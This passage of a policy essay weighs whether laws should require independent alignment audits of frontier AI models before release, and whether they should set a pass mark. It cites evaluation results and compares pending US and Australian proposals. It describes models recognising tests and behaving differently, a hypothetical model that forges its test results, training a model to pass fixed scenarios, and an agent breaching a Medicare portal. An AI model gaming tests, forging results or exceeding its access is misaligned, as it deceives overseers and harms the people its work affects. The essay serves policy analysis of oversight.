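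UK AISI has carried out and published evaluations of this kind, so that claim is too strong for alignment audits. But the results depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra's rate of attacks on outside targets in UK AISI's exercises ranged from 0.4 to 32 per cent, and nobody yet knows which figure is closest to how Astra behaves with customers. If a legislature wrote one of these exercises into law, its choice of exercise would largely determine whether Astra passed.

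A single legal limit is harder to justify when some models recognise tests. In the November exercises, Astra called the results fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility of an alignment test. A law that applied the same limit to both models would treat their results as comparable when they are not.

It also matters how often the auditors themselves are wrong. Researchers can measure this by training a hidden flaw into a model and asking auditors who don't know about it to investigate. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 new models are seriously deceptive, that auditors catch 8 of those 10, and that they wrongly flag 9 of the 90 sound models. (These figures are invented, and real ones would vary with the type of flaw and the auditors' access.)

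| | Deceptive | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the auditors | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Cleared by the auditors | 2 | 81 | 83 |

If the law barred every flagged model, more than half of the models it kept off the market would be sound, and two deceptive ones would still go on sale. Such a ban would be hard to defend in court. But the audit is still very useful as information. Before the audit, each model has a 10 per cent chance of being deceptive. Afterwards, a flagged model has a 47 per cent chance and a cleared one about 2 per cent. A developer whose model was flagged would have good reason to investigate further before launch.

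Immature measurements are a strong argument against a pass mark but only a weak one against requiring an audit. They also give legislators a reason to require more information about each audit, such as how often the model seemed to notice it was being tested.

### Tests that go out of date

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill before Congress, for not "baking detailed technical standards into law". Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, which would propose their own methods. The department would have to revoke a licence if technology made the holder's methods obsolete. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and campaigns for it, argues that "freezing" rules won't work because AI changes faster than any law can.

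A fixed test also encourages developers to train their models to pass it. Heron, the hypothetical model that forges test results, might learn to behave perfectly in the simulated software company described in the statute but still forge results in a simulated hospital.

Carmakers have done something similar. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official laboratory test and cut emissions while it lasted. The European Union kept its emission limits and, from 2017, added tests on the open road, where varying routes and traffic make it harder for software to detect a test. Alignment auditors don't have an equally good equivalent. The closest is probably a review of how the model behaves in real use, which can't begin in earnest until the model is released or used internally.

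The objection is convincing against listing scenarios in a statute, but less so against setting rules for the parts of an audit that change slowly. For example, whether a model deceives its supervisor will still matter in five years. A law could specify the kinds of misbehaviour to look for, the access auditors need and the minimum number of scenarios, and leave auditors to write the scenarios and keep them secret until the test. A regulator could revise the numbers as methods improve, much as Chinese officials replaced their 2024 technical standard the following year.

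Licensing doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. The FRONTIER Act would sensibly leave it to Commerce Department officials, rather than legislators, to decide whether an applicant's methods were adequate, but those officials would still need some idea of what a good alignment test looks like.

### Disclosure before rules

California's legislators had another reason for restraint. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains how SB 53 applies it. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma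 by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can build on.

Disclosure is a reasonable first step, but developers can disclose only what they have measured, and SB 53 lets them choose what to measure. Suppose one company reports that its model deceived a supervisor in 2 per cent of runs, another reports "no concerning deception", and a third has not tested for it. A legislator who read all three reports would have almost nothing on which to base a limit. If all three companies had run a similar minimum test, the legislator could at least compare the results.

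The "verify" half is also thin. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as one that empowers government bodies to check what companies claim, although SB 53 includes no right of inspection. They accept that more must follow. In their view, SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and California will need to do three things:

- strengthen the organisations and methods available for evaluating and assessing models
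- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve very quickly

The original experts recommended third-party assessment as well as disclosure. Read this way, the disclosure argument is about which step should come first, and its supporters are now calling for the next one. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, even Anthropic (2026) called transparency alone "not sufficient" for advanced AI.

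### Cost and competition

Delaying a release for an audit costs a developer more than the auditors' fee. Ten auditors working on Heron for 20 business days at $2,500 a day each would charge $500,000, which is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer under SB 53. Computing costs would add to that. But if Heron would earn $3 million a day once on sale, and the audit held up its release for those four weeks, the developer would have to wait for $84 million in revenue. Most of that would arrive later, unless a rival launched first and took the customers.

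The delay can be much shorter than four weeks. Signatories of the EU Code normally have to arrange outside evaluations before release anyway, and auditors could examine Heron's alignment while other evaluators tested its hacking skills. But developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so auditors would have to repeat some tests on the final version.

Technology groups also complain that differing state rules create an excessive compliance burden, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That complaint supports having one audit that several governments accept, and it would apply equally if every state required only paperwork. Legislators can protect small companies by exempting them. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, quotes a supporter who likes the bill because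 smaller innovators would escape "unnecessary federal red tape". The bill's toughest duties would apply only to developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

International competition is a stronger objection. Researchers at GovAI noted in June 2026 that frontier companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and Britain, or not at all. If one country alone required an audit, it might get some models later than its neighbours, especially if its market was small. The risk is lower for the United States, because few developers could do without its market. Chinese companies already have to satisfy their own regulator before a public launch, which weakens the argument that requiring audits would mean losing a race with China.

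### Companies that mark their own work

But developers now judge their own models while under pressure to sell them, which is an argument for writing the tests and the pass mark into law. "No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, when she and two colleagues outlined a federal safety bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work.

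Self-assessment can go wrong even if nobody lies. Suppose Heron's developer tries five versions of its honesty test and finds forgery rates of 0.1, 0.5, 2, 4 and 9 per cent. Its staff must then decide which version is the most realistic. Because the launch date depends on their choice and all five versions have real flaws, they will probably find good reasons to prefer one that gave a low rate. If someone else had fixed the method beforehand, the staff would not have this choice.

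Uncertain measurements are also an argument for a legal minimum. Alignment tests can be designed in many defensible ways, and whoever picks the design has a great deal of influence over the result. At present that is usually the developer, which has more room to choose a flattering design than it would if only one were clearly right.

Some developers agree that the law should go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared AI with cars, aviation and medicines, and wrote in June that it was time to "go beyond transparency" to binding rules, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic already runs alignment tests and has METR staff on site, so a testing duty would burden it less than a rival that does neither. That is a reason to look closely at what Anthropic proposes, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong.

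### A required audit without a required result

Legislators could require the audit and leave out the pass mark. A law of this kind might contain four rules:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer gives a licensed, independent auditor the final model, its chain of thought and its specification for at least 20 business days.
2. The auditor writes at least 50 scenarios and uses them to test whether the model deceives people, conceals its goals, cheats on tasks or resists correction.
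3. The auditor reports how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred, in what circumstances, and how often the model seemed to notice the test.
4. The developer publishes the report by the day of release, with its reasons for going ahead.

If the law required an audit but set no pass mark, a developer could still release a model that had done badly. The National Environmental Policy Act has worked this way in the United States since 1970. A federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, but may approve it even if the effects are bad. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the law forbids uninformed decisions but does not forbid unwise ones.

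Requiring a procedure would meet the objection to immature measurements fairly well. Astra's very different results could all appear in one report, with an explanation of how the exercises differed, and nobody would have to choose between them. Governor Hochul found New York's original bill too vague, while critics of fixed tests fear too much detail. A required procedure would suit both sides because it can specify what the developer must do without defining a safe score.

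The remaining weakness is that developers can choose a lenient auditor. A strict auditor writes harder scenarios than a lenient one, so its clients' models look worse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argued that because a draft bill from Anthropic would not license auditors, they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available", as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Licensing would exclude the worst auditors but might not stop developers from preferring the most lenient of the rest. It would work better if the regulator assigned the auditor, or if every auditor had to include a few common scenarios so that readers could see who was lenient.

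Training a model just to pass the test would be harder, because most scenarios would be new each time. The reused scenarios would leak, so the regulator would have to replace them regularly.

Supporters of disclosure should have little to object to, since this rule requires disclosure and ensures that there are audit results to publish. After two years, legislators might have several dozen comparable audits. They could see whether models that did badly in the audits also caused problems in use, and whether any behaviour could be measured well enough to justify a legal limit.

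The strongest objection is that required audits could be slow and expensive. Environmental law shows how delays can grow. In the 2010s, a full environmental study took about four and a half years on average, partly because agencies wrote longer and longer documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Congress imposed deadlines and page limits in 2023. A law on alignment audits should therefore set both a minimum and a maximum duration. The maximum might be 30 business days, after which the developer could publish whatever the auditor had completed and release the model.

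An obvious objection to relying on publication is that the original Heron, which forged its results in one run out of five, could still go on sale. Customers would know about the forgery, though, and a developer that sold it as a safety-testing tool would be in a very weak position if sued. The European Commission would also have a documented reason to open an investigation. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, publication is clearly not enough, and a government would need a separate power to stop the release. The case for that power doesn't depend on a general pass mark, because an official can recognise an extreme result without settling whether the limit for ordinary deception should be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

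On balance, there is a strong case for requiring the audit now, but not yet for a pass mark. New York could move part of the way without a new statute by using its office's power over what developers publish.

### What the pending proposals would add

None of the three main proposals now before legislators or the public sets a pass mark for alignment, and none clearly requires an alignment audit before release.

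| Proposal | Timing | Content | Pass condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | Periodic evaluations | No required alignment test reported | None for release; a judge may suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Assessments at least every six months | Minimum requirements left to the Commerce Department | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", but not as a condition of release |
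| Australia's plan | Not announced | "Independent evaluation" | Not announced |

Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating its draft AI safety bill in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically evaluate each company and its models. If they found an imminent risk, the department could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

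The framework behind the draft is a little more specific about content, with Anthropic proposing that developers test their models against four categories of risk and publish a summary. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, says the aim is to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". That wording covers what a model can do and how well the company contains it, so a court could consider the model's tendencies only indirectly, as a reason to think the safeguards insufficient.

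The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write rules that include "minimum requirements for assessments". Officials could try to use that power to require tests for deception, which New York's office probably can't do. Developers might object that the bill defines an assessment as a review of their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and doesn't mention testing the model. Officials could answer that nobody can judge safeguards against loss of control without knowing how the model behaves. The assessments would also cover models in internal use, which a rule tied to release would miss.

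The bill sets a peculiar standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Read literally, this would allow a model with expected benefits of $10 billion to carry a 5 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $5 billion. The standard would therefore allow more danger from more useful models. Heron's forgeries would count for little unless they made a catastrophe more likely. If a licensed organisation found a model's safeguards inadequate, the developer would have to respond in writing within 14 days but could keep selling the model, unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order.

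Congress may vote on a different version of this bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The reported changes include audits related to AI that helps build new AI, but no test for deception. If the bill does not pass before early January, it will lapse, and Trahan would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

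After an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal, Australia's government announced on November 10 that companies wanting to operate in the country would have to "allow independent evaluation of their models" or face significant penalties. The law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement came without draft legislation, a start date or a definition of which models it would cover. A duty to allow evaluation is also weaker than a duty to obtain one, because the developer might be able to launch Heron without an evaluation if no evaluator asked for access.

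Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that, according to officials, the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. That would prevent developers from choosing a lenient auditor, provided the institute can find enough qualified staff. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour, so its drafters already have a reason to include such behaviour in the evaluations.
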